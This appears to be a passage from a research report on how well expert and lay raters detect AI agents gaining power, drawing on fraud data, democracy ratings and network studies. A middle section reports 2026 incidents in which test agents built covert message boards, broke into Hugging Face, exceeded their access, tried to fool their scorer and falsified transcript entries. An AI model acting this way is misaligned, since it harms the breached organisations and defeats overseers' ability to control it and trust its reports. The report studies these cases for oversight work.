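Each term could pass as routine, but together they mean the company may have to pay a new price before any employee has heard of it, and only the agent decides whether to object. A junior lawyer who compares each term with a standard contract might approve all three. A lawyer who has handled a dispute about a missed notice would be more likely to connect them. A purchasing manager with no legal training might also connect them if she asks how she would find out about a price rise.

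An experiment could give senior lawyers, junior lawyers and purchasing staff two versions of this contract: the original and one that also sends notices to a named employee. The second version would show whether the lawyers had understood the danger or simply disliked the ten-day term. With enough contracts of this kind, the discordant cases would show whether legal expertise narrows the gap or moves it.

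### What the gorilla experiment shows

The best-known example of experts overlooking something obvious comes from radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

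Drew, Võ and Wolfe also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them reported the gorilla, while four of the radiologists did. If the two groups were equally likely to see it, all four detections would have come from the radiologists about 5% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training doesn't prevent this kind of failure, and weak evidence that training makes it less likely. It doesn't support the claims that expertise causes the blindness or that experts overlook more than other people.

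The untrained observers aren't a perfect comparison, because searching a lung scan is much harder for someone who has never seen one, and the effort may have left them little attention for anything else. Missing a gorilla also wouldn't harm a patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five radiology papers on the subject, and the unexpected objects in them included medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. In agent logs, the equivalent would be a gain of power outside the rater's assignment, such as a change in who approves payments when a security engineer is checking the log for misused credentials.

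A specific instruction can also make people miss what it leaves out. Asking programmers to look for security issues helped them find security flaws, but the radiologists who missed the gorilla also had a specific task, which was to look for something else. An instruction to look for new permissions might help raters find more of them but make them less likely to notice that staff have come to depend on the agent. Researchers who test an instruction should therefore also plant gains in power that it doesn't mention.

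### Knowledge, confidence and instructions

In these experiments, expertise most clearly helped people judge how much damage a known flaw could do. This improves accuracy, but it would improve sensitivity only if the person noticed the flaw in the first place. The evidence that expertise improves detection is weaker. People who had taken security courses were more likely to find the textbook flaw, but the association was unclear after accounting for other differences, and the radiologists' advantage over untrained observers is based on four people.

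Training mainly made people more confident in their judgments of how much access an attacker needs. This is a problem for anyone who settles disagreements between raters by deferring to the most confident one. If the same pattern holds for judgments of agent logs, a confident expert deserves more weight on what a permission could lead to than on whether the task required it.

Instructions had the largest effect on finding flaws, and they cost almost nothing. A developer should therefore improve the instructions before paying for expertise, and then measure how much expertise adds. An experiment could randomly assign security engineers and lay raters either to review a log in general or to look specifically for power gains. If lay raters matched the engineers when given the specific instructions, the engineers' advantage came mostly from their attention to power gains. If the engineers still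 did better, they were probably better at tracing consequences.

Such an experiment would need more people than most of the experiments described here. If engineers catch 61% of gains and lay raters 46%, both after the specific request, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, each judging one gain, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several logs would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of logs, because a person who catches one gain is more likely to catch the next.

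### Why a slow gain is harder to judge than a planted flaw

A planted flaw is in a known place, so researchers can check whether a reviewer has pointed to it. In the code for buying holiday, it was the line that failed to reject negative numbers. The agent at the wholesaler took control of approvals through dozens of ordinary messages, and a rater could not mark any single one as the point where it happened. Two raters might both recognise that the agent had gained control but choose different messages, and a poorly designed scoring rule would count that as a disagreement.

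A security flaw is usually a flaw whatever the program is for. MD5, for example, is a poor way to protect passwords in any program. But whether a permission is excessive depends on the task, so even when researchers have planted a gain in power, the rater still has to work out what the agent needed.

The experiments are also easier than reviewing real logs. Participants in *Less is More* reviewed 160 lines of code containing two flaws, and most knew that security was the subject. A rater of real logs may read thousands of harmless lines and start to expect that the next log will be harmless too. The detection rates from code review therefore probably overstate how often the same people would catch a slow gain in power.

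Finally, unlike code under review, an organisation changes as people get used to the agent. A rater who read the wholesaler's log only up to 10 March would have been right to find no dependence, because none had developed yet.

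## How real gains of power came to light

Raters who read a log see only what was recorded, usually after the event, while colleagues see a change as it happens. For thirty years, investigators of workplace fraud have recorded who first noticed each case, and these records provide a large body of evidence on how professional reviewers and ordinary colleagues perform outside experiments.

### Who notices workplace fraud

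*Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), the newest edition of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' Report to the Nations, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated. It defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so fraud requires intent, unlike power acquisition.

| First detected by | Share of frauds | Median duration | Median loss |
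|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| External audit | 3% at most | 18 months | $334,000 |

The losses are from a smaller set of 1,044 cases, and external auditors detected only 37 of those.

Tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit did. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips alone therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit.

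One likely reason is that colleagues know things that never enter the accounts. At the furniture wholesaler, purchasing staff would know that they had stopped emailing finance about approvals, though no invoice would show it. Fraudsters also tamper with the records that auditors read. They tried to conceal the fraud in 89% of the cases, most often by creating false paper documents (39%) or altering real ones (33%). An auditor may accept a false delivery note even though a warehouse worker would know that nothing arrived.

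The usefulness of tips is an argument for local knowledge, which crowdworkers reading an agent's log lack. They also lack the professional training that some people who send tips may have, since an accountant's report about a colleague counts as a tip. To get the benefit of tips, a developer would have to ask the people who work alongside the agent and give them somewhere to report what they notice. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one, although organisations that set up such channels may also be better run in other ways.

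### Why the comparison is unfair to auditors

Employees far outnumber auditors. In a hypothetical company with 500 staff and three internal auditors, employees report 24 frauds and the auditors find 15. That is five frauds per auditor and about one for every 21 employees. The auditors also see only a sample of transactions, whereas the employees are there all year.

The statistics record only who noticed each fraud first. If a clerk reports a fraud today, an auditor who was due to check the account next month isn't counted. So the figures can't fill in the table of discordant cases described earlier, because nobody knows which of the frauds reported in tips an auditor would have caught, or which of the frauds that auditors found had already been half suspected by a colleague.

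External auditors look worst in the table, but the long durations may reflect the kind of fraud they find more than how quickly they work. They mostly check whether a company's accounts are materially right, so they are likely to find frauds that have grown large. Frauds involving misstated financial accounts, for example, lasted a median of 24 months and caused a median loss of $1 million, however they came to light.

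The most serious gap in the data is the absence of undetected frauds. If as many frauds stayed hidden as came out, tips would have exposed about 21% of the true total and internal audit about 7%. Nobody knows how many stayed hidden, so neither share is a sensitivity, meaning the proportion of all frauds that a method detects. A type of fraud that both colleagues and auditors overlook would not appear in the data.

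Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds sooner than either group, after a median of seven months, and account reconciliation caught them after eight. But each method was the first to detect at most 5% of the cases. Both presumably work well only on frauds that leave a mismatch in the figures.

### How people noticed the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

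| Gain of access | Who or what noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI system, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and on-call responders | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days to recognise the level of control |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | Access cut off within about 2 days |
| The same break-in | OpenAI's security responders, comparing notes with Hugging Face | 9 days to identify its own agents |
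| Agent opens files on the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | About 54 days |

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal system as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

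In the three-step model, these specialists noticed the activity and traced at least part of its consequence, but failed at the last step by judging it tolerable. They may have thought it was normal because a cybersecurity test is supposed to contain attacks, though this is a guess at their reasoning. Hindsight also makes any warning look clearer than it was.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the same system and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the system offline and revoked the agents' access, and testing resumed on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for detection and response had not grasped the significance of the message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. The response had removed the agents' technical access but not their ability to organise. This may have been a security engineer's blind spot,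 or it may have been a simple failure to pass information upwards, since the responders of 27 June already knew about the message board.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Each company had only part of the evidence until 20 July, when the responders warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion.

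*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that outside forensic experts supported Hugging Face and that CrowdStrike, a security firm, worked with OpenAI. Hugging Face's head start probably came as much from its position as from its skill, because the damage was on its own servers. The customers and vendors who send in tips about fraud are in a similar position.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to the company statement recounted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Nobody running the portal had noticed it. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", more than any team of people could read.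 By then the reviewers also knew what an agent could do, which the staff on call in June did not. Programmers in the code-review experiments likewise found far more flaws after someone told them what to look for.

OpenAI waited another 30 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency's cybersecurity team read the email almost 36 hours later. By 15 September, five days after the email, it had confirmed the vulnerability OpenAI described, with help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. The agency had not detected the problem on its own in the twelve weeks before the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

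Anthropic and Google have also disclosed breaches by their models during tests. In Google's case, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May 2026. It doesn't say who noticed or how long it took, so the incident doesn't help compare one kind of observer with another.

All these incidents came to light through an alert, a breakdown, a victim who was watching, or a later search. If an agent gained access and none of these followed, the incident would be missing from the record. The Medicare breach was nearly missed, because OpenAI might have had no reason to search its old runs that summer if Hugging Face had not noticed its own intruders.

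### What did the agents want?

Once the intrusion was public, experts had to judge why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The remedy may depend on the reason. Hiding the test answers better would help if the agents were trying to get them, but not if they were trying to deceive whoever marked the test.

Early accounts favoured the first explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI said they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out, with some caution, what it could do.

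Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

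Their argument is based on what the agents already had. Many agents were confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible to complete as set. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. More answers would not have solved that problem, but knowing how the scorer worked might have. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

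OpenAI's technical report appeared on the same day and stayed closer to the earlier account. It describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the tests, and says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, data sets and solutions relevant to their work. The two readings overlap, because an agent that fools the scorer also passes the test. But an agent that tries to make a false solution look genuine has stopped trying to solve the task, and OpenAI's wording obscures this. The transcripts better support Wijk and colleagues' explanation of the attack as a whole, though individual agents had other reasons as well. Some were trying to help their "peers", and one leading agent was acting on the possibility that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test itself.

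The experts mostly agreed. All of these accounts treat the attack as connected to the test, and none attributes it to a wish to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which fits the investigators' finding that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. The experts differed more on how alarming the incident was. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

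The organisations did not all reach their judgements independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. METR and Redwood investigated jointly, so theirs counts as one judgement, and it partly informed OpenAI's report. Nobody had the experts label the transcripts separately, so there is no agreement coefficient. Hugging Face had the traces on its own servers, while the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. This difference in evidence may explain the disagreement about motive better than any difference in the experts' training.

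### How the investigators' own judgement changed

Wijk and colleagues revised their account substantially after seeing more evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion, and received a much fuller set on their third visit. Until then, they had thought that a name recurring in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It actually referred to an agent, usually one that assigned work to hundreds of others. Experts who misread the name could have missed which agent was directing the others, a kind of influence that no single action reveals.

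The investigators' figures also depended on which behavior they counted. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, under looser criteria that included other kinds of interference with the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had falsified. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Anyone who labels agent logs may eventually have to work, as auditors sometimes do, with records altered by the party under review.

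If each transcript had contained only a million tokens (word fragments), one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours to read each one and more than thirty working years to read them all. Many were several times longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked what they could.

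The model's summaries often reflected the point of view of the agent they described. In one episode, an agent misleadingly described a change it proposed to Hugging Face's private code. The investigators considered this plainly malicious and deceptive, but the model's summary did not make that clear. A second review by the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. A human expert would probably not accept approval from fellow intruders as authorisation. The investigators expected that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but they did not test this.

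### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, agreed to its questions, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators wrote that they knew of no important deletions beyond those they had marked. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

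The agreement excluded how well OpenAI had detected and investigated the incident, so the dates of its internal alerts rest largely on its own word. OpenAI had little reason to invent those dates, since they are embarrassing, but it could have left out other warnings. Outside evidence on the Medicare case is better from the time OpenAI sent its email, because the Australian government released its correspondence to parliament. For the twelve weeks before that, the public again depends mostly on OpenAI's account.

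No lay raters judged any of this material, and it is unclear how badly they would have done. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which a reader can understand without security training. In their messages to each other, however, the agents packed technical terms and abbreviations into long strings that even the investigators struggled to interpret. Giving security engineers and lay raters the same transcripts, with and without the reasoning, would show how much of the experts' advantage depends on reading the actions themselves. OpenAI holds those transcripts but limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

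## Expert and public ratings of power in governments and organisations

Political scientists often ask country experts whether a president is accumulating power, because political leaders leave no transcripts of their reasoning. This is probably the closest human parallel to labelling AI agents' logs, since a leader can also gain power through steps that each look lawful. The experts' ratings can seldom be checked against known correct answers, and researchers have argued at length over how far to trust them.

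### How country experts rate democracy

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has about 4,200 country experts. Most hold advanced degrees and are citizens or residents of the country they rate. They mainly answer narrow questions in their own field, such as the courts or the media, for one country and year at a time. One of the broader questions is whether a national election was free and fair. Answers run from 0 (the election was fundamentally flawed) to 4 (any faults were largely unintentional and had no significant consequences).

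Five to ten experts typically answer each question. Their answers usually have a standard deviation of 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one point on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of this disagreement arises because experts use the scale differently. V-Dem's statistical model allows for that by giving each expert their own cut-off points:

expert r gives rating k if τ(r, k) < z + e ≤ τ(r, k + 1)

Here z is the country's true position, e is the expert's random error, and τ(r, k) is the cut-off a country must pass before expert r gives it a k. Suppose an election's true position is 2.6. A lenient expert gives a 3 to anything above 2.3, while a strict one gives a 3 only above 2.8. Even if both perceive the election identically, the lenient expert answers 3 and the strict one 2. The model can estimate these cut-offs by comparing each expert's ratings with those of colleagues over many years, and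 can then treat the two answers as consistent with the same true position.

The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to rise when their colleagues' ratings fall. This limits the effect of careless rating, but it would also reduce the influence of an expert who regularly noticed gains in power that the others missed.

A change in cut-offs is harder to correct when all the experts make it together. Suppose that after years of alarming news both experts raise their cut-offs by 0.4. The lenient one now gives a 3 only at 2.7 or above, so both answer 2. They would have given the same answers under their old cut-offs if the election's true position had fallen to 2.2, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether elections got worse or the experts got stricter.

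### Little and Meng's challenge

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that this might have happened. They compared expert ratings with indicators that need less judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. The experts' scores had declined modestly over the previous decade, but most of the other indicators had not.

| Indicator | Trend in recent decades |
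|---|---|
| Ruling parties that lose elections | Roughly flat since about 2000 |
| Winning party's share of seats | Slightly down |
| Countries with term limits for the leader | Flat |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Up since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Down since about 2008 |

From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34.

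Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between experts and indicators. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert can recognise, or the experts may have become harsher. In their formal model, the second possibility works like this:

change in measured democracy = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

They think bias explains at least part of the gap. Their evidence includes a data set of reported attacks on democracy, in which the average number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. They accept that this could reflect more attacks as well as more reporting. A similar problem affects research on human rights, where better monitoring uncovers more abuses and can make a country look worse even if its government hasn't changed. Better monitoring of AI agents could likewise lead raters to flag more power gains.

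Their clearest example of a shifting standard comes from Polity, another democracy index. After the 2016 election, Polity lowered the United States' score from 10 to 8, below its score from before women could vote. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Haiti's and Somalia's. Someone could reasonably believe that American democracy had weakened and still find that comparison absurd.

Little and Meng argue against the idea that leaders now undermine democracy by subtler methods. Such leaders presumably want to stay in power, so if they had become better at it, ruling parties should be winning more often, and they aren't. This is good evidence against a worldwide rise in successful takeovers, but weaker evidence against a rise in attempts, since voters may have punished the leaders who tried. Election results also wouldn't reveal a leader who had gained control of the courts but not yet faced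 a close election, much as the consequences of an AI agent's actions wouldn't reveal access it hasn't used.

### Do experts share a mood?

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defended V-Dem's method in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They looked for signs of what they call "bad-vibes bias", in which general pessimism lowers the ratings. They argue that this bias would make scores fall in most countries and on most questions. But from 2012 to 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change.

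They also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings, which V-Dem allows them to revise each year. On any one question, fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed a score since 2019, and the changes were not systematically downward.

Neither test is decisive. Experts' pessimism would probably matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, so it needn't lower every country's score. The small number of revisions is also compatible with bias, because an expert who judges this year more harshly but leaves the old ratings alone will produce the false decline that worries Little and Meng. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that their model would probably not correct for experts who all became stricter at the same time. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng welcome the tests but say none directly addresses a shared bias that changes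 over time.

A later experiment in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether thinking about global decline makes experts gloomier about their own country. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If thinking about global decline has this effect, those who answered the global question first should have given their own country lower ratings. The survey also asked about the quality of local restaurants, which global politics shouldn't affect. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

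| Trend in the expert's own country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The global question made experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experts can keep global trends separate from the subject they know. They may be right, but the intervals for the two effects overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that the effects differ. The question was also a mild prompt for people who already believed the world was getting worse. A decade of news could have changed their standards even if one more reminder had little effect.

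The researchers also compared the survey answers with the same experts' V-Dem ratings. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world recorded somewhat steeper declines in their own country, even compared with other experts on that country. For questions about liberal democracy, the difference in recorded trend between experts with the most pessimistic and most optimistic views of the world was 0.09 of the full rating scale.

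Marquardt and colleagues describe this relationship as small. It is small relative to the whole scale, but so is the decline at issue. These experts recorded an average fall of only 0.03 on those questions. Their average answer about the world was 0.18. If it had been neutral (0.5), the same relationship would predict a trend about 0.03 higher, enough to cancel the decline. This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a bias too small to notice in any single rating could still matter for the trend. It doesn't show that pessimism caused the decline. Experts who see more damage at home may become more pessimistic about the world as a result, and views of local trends were more closely related to the ratings than views of global ones.

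Changes in raters' standards can also make it hard to track AI power acquisition over time. Raters may well be quicker to flag an agent that gives itself extra access after news reports in the summer of 2026 described agents breaking into other organisations' systems. A rising share of flagged logs could then reflect agents behaving worse, raters becoming stricter, or both.

Developers can deal with shifts in raters' standards better than V-Dem can. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected years back to 1900, which gives them a longer frame of reference, but country experts always know which year they are rating. Developers can remove the dates from old logs and mix them with new ones. If raters in October flag twice as many of January's logs as they did in January, their standard must have changed, because the logs are the same.

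### Gains that simple indicators miss

Knutsen and colleagues also dispute that indicators needing less judgement are less likely to mislead. In their view, recent decline has come mostly from elected leaders who keep holding elections but gradually concentrate power by weakening the press, the courts and civil society. V-Dem's own ratings fit this account. Questions about elections were the least likely to show a significant fall, while those about censorship, free expression and repression of civil society were among the most likely. The two sides therefore agree about elections more than the tone of their dispute suggests.

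It is harder to judge what a formal rule means in context. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa removed term limits so that he could seek a third term. In Turkey, according to Knutsen and colleagues, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted term limits as part of centralising his authority. An index that gives a point for term limits would record the Turkish change as an improvement. Similarly, in the payments password case, a simple security score could wrongly reward the agent for removing unused staff accounts.

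Knutsen and colleagues also warn that an indicator can lose its value once people know about it. For example, one test for election fraud checks vote counts for odd digit patterns, since officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. After researchers publish the test, dishonest officials can randomise the digits. A checklist for power gains could similarly become less useful. If developers train agents to avoid every item on it, the remaining gains will tend to be ones the checklist omits, even if no agent intends to hide anything.

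Even apparently factual indicators require some judgement. In one data set Little and Meng used, which records facts about elections, pairs of coders agreed in 83% of cases on average, and in as few as 58% for some items. Little and Meng reply that differences of degree still matter, and that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from those that experts rate. They add that anyone who believes leaders have weakened people's rights must explain why those leaders aren't staying in power longer.

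The truth may lie between these two positions. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three democracy indices. They found evidence of decline, but it started later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. Experts may therefore have exaggerated a real change. They may also have noticed part of it before it appeared in the observable record, and these data can't separate these explanations.

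For agent logs, it makes sense to use both kinds of measure and investigate where they differ. If the experts flag a log but the list of permissions shows nothing wrong, someone should ask the experts which consequence they have in mind. V-Dem's critics can't easily do this for past ratings. In their rejoinder, Little and Meng quote the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who point out that only the coders know which events motivated their scores. Experts labelling agent logs could avoid that problem by writing down the reason for each label and citing the relevant lines.

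### Political scientists and the public

V-Dem has no parallel panel of lay raters, but Bright Line Watch, a project that monitors democracy in the United States, compares expert and public ratings. Since early 2017 it has asked political scientists which principles of democracy matter most and how well the country upholds them. Bright Line Watch's *The Health of American Democracy* (2017) compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans.

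*New Bright Line Watch survey results*, a summary by Nyhan, one of the project's directors, reports that the public often gave worse ratings than the experts did, especially in the areas that experts considered most important. People who disapproved of President Trump were particularly concerned. The public and the experts also often disagreed about which principles mattered most. The experts saw substantial erosion, especially in the checks and balances between branches of government.

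A low rating doesn't show that someone has recognised a particular gain in power. A voter who thinks the whole system is corrupt may give every principle a low rating without knowing that a court has lost some of its authority. She may have high sensitivity, in the sense used for agent logs, only because she flags almost everything.

Party loyalty strongly affects the public's answers. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that the gap between Democrats and Republicans had reached a record by September 2025. American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say* reports that in 2026 Democrats rated American democracy lower than the experts did, while Republicans rated it higher.

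An average can hide this kind of division among the public. In July 2026 the experts' mean rating was 60 out of 100. If half the public answered 45 and the other half 75, the public's mean would also be 60, though hardly anyone agreed with the experts. A developer who compares only the average labels of experts and lay raters could miss a similar split. Raters who dislike AI companies might flag nearly every log and AI enthusiasts almost none, while the overall rate looked reasonable. The developer could easily ask raters about their attitudes to AI first and then report the results for each group.

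The experts in these surveys are political science faculty at American colleges and universities, so they share a profession and a country. Their ratings can change quickly. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports that the mean fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 that April, then gradually recovered to 60. The recovery is evidence that the ratings don't just reflect steadily growing pessimism, but it doesn't prove that the experts were tracking real events, because moods can also improve.

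Academics in the United States lean towards the Democrats, but this does not seem to fully explain their low ratings of democracy, because they rated it higher than Democrats in the public did. Their ratings fell between those of the two parties, but that doesn't make them right, since the truth may not be in the middle.

Little and Meng also raise the concern that people willing to spend time rating democracy may be those most worried about it. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) examined 19 waves of Bright Line Watch's expert surveys. Little and Meng accept that the study found no sign of greater pessimism among experts with more interest in the task. Developers should check for the same problem, since many people who volunteer to look for power-seeking in AI systems presumably believe it is dangerous.

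Bright Line Watch also asks experts to rate particular political events by how abnormal and how important they are, a method that would adapt well to agent logs. Separate ratings matter because a step can be routine and still shift power. An engineer might call the furniture wholesaler's service account normal, yet agree that it gives the agent lasting access. A single question about whether the action was suspicious would miss the second judgement. We can learn more from the published survey results about how experts and the public rate broad principles than about whether they judge the same power-concentrating steps differently.

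### When crowds can match experts

Crowdworkers have done very well at some political coding. Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, used them to place political parties on scales of economic and social policy. They divided party manifestos into sentences and asked crowdworkers what each sentence was about and which way it leaned. The combined answers gave positions comparable to those that experts produced from the same texts, and took less time. Political Science Now's *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* adds that the method worked with different kinds of political text and in several languages.

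The design explains much of this success. The researchers give workers text that contains most of what they need to judge it. A worker who reads that a party would cut taxes on business, for example, can place the sentence without knowing how the party behaved in office. The researchers also combine the answers, so no worker has to see how hundreds of sentences fit together, and random mistakes tend to cancel out.

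V-Dem's experts must also find out what happened, decide which sources to believe, and combine the evidence into one rating. In *Experts, Coders, and Crowds*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2017) compared crowdsourced answers with expert surveys and found that they differed substantially when the task required knowledge of the concept and its context. The crowds weren't necessarily wrong, but one group can't simply replace the other. Crowds could also cost more than experts in work that covered many countries.

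Agent logs fall between these two kinds of work. The rater receives the text, as Benoit's workers did, and that may be enough to judge overreach. A rater who sees both the instruction and the command may need no further context to notice that an agent posted a message nobody requested. Judging an indirect gain in power is closer to V-Dem's work, because the rater must know what people outside the log can still do. Averaging the labels of single actions wouldn't capture such a gain, because four connected steps can give an agent power even if each is harmless on its own. Averaging suits manifestos better, since a party's position is something like the average of its sentences.

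### Who sees informal power at work?

Inside an organisation, much of the relevant context is who depends on whom. The official chart shows who reports to each manager, but not who people ask for help, a pattern organisational researchers call the advice network.

In 1990 David Krackhardt published a study of how well the employees of a small entrepreneurial firm understood their own networks. He asked each employee about their colleagues' relationships as well as their own, which gave him each person's view of the whole firm's network. He then compared these views with the network based on people's reports of their own relationships.

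Colleagues saw employees as more powerful when those employees knew more accurately who went to whom for advice. This association remained after Krackhardt controlled for the employees' formal rank and their own position in the advice network. Knowing accurately who was friends with whom was not associated with a reputation for power. Krackhardt argued that knowing how advice flows can itself be a source of power, because it shows a person whose support matters and who can block a decision.

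The study covered one small firm, and causation could run the other way if influential people hear more about how the firm works. It is still useful for choosing raters because employees with access to much the same events differed in how well they understood the relationships around them, so working somewhere does not guarantee that a person can see who has influence there.

Later research suggests that power can also make people less observant. In experiments published in 2011, Brent Simpson, Barry Markovsky and Mike Steketee found that people with little power perceived social networks more accurately than powerful people did. One likely reason is that people who depend on others need to keep track of them more.

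In 2018, Blaine Landis and colleagues published a study of brokerage, in which someone connects two people who have no direct link. Employees of a marketing and media agency who felt more powerful tended to see fewer opportunities for brokerage in their advice networks. In a separate experiment, people made to feel powerful also saw fewer opportunities than actually existed.

Krackhardt measured power by reputation, while the later experiments changed how much power people had or felt they had, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. An accurate map could help someone gain influence, and that influence could later make them less careful about updating it. No study followed the same people long enough to show both stages.

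The purchasing agent at the furniture wholesaler also acquired brokerage when it became the only link between purchasing and finance. If the research on power applies there, the manager who introduced the agent may be slow to notice this, especially if her own requests still get quick answers. A junior buyer who waits for approvals every day has more reason to know that nobody in finance will answer without the agent. This is a prediction, since the studies concerned relationships among people, but it is consistent with the fact that employees' tips expose more workplace fraud than internal audits do.

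### Choosing raters who know the organisation

An organisational specialist reading a log from outside would know that go-betweens can gain power, but not whether the two departments still had another way to reach each other. The junior buyer would know that, even without a word for brokerage. For indirect gains of this type, a rater's position in the organisation and local knowledge may therefore matter more than credentials.

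V-Dem's experts usually have both specialist training and inside knowledge, so their ratings can't show how much each advantage contributes. An experiment on agent logs could separate the two by comparing four groups: specialists and lay people from inside the organisation, and specialists and lay people from outside it. If insiders without training caught more dependence than outside specialists did, a developer would do better to interview staff than to hire consultants.

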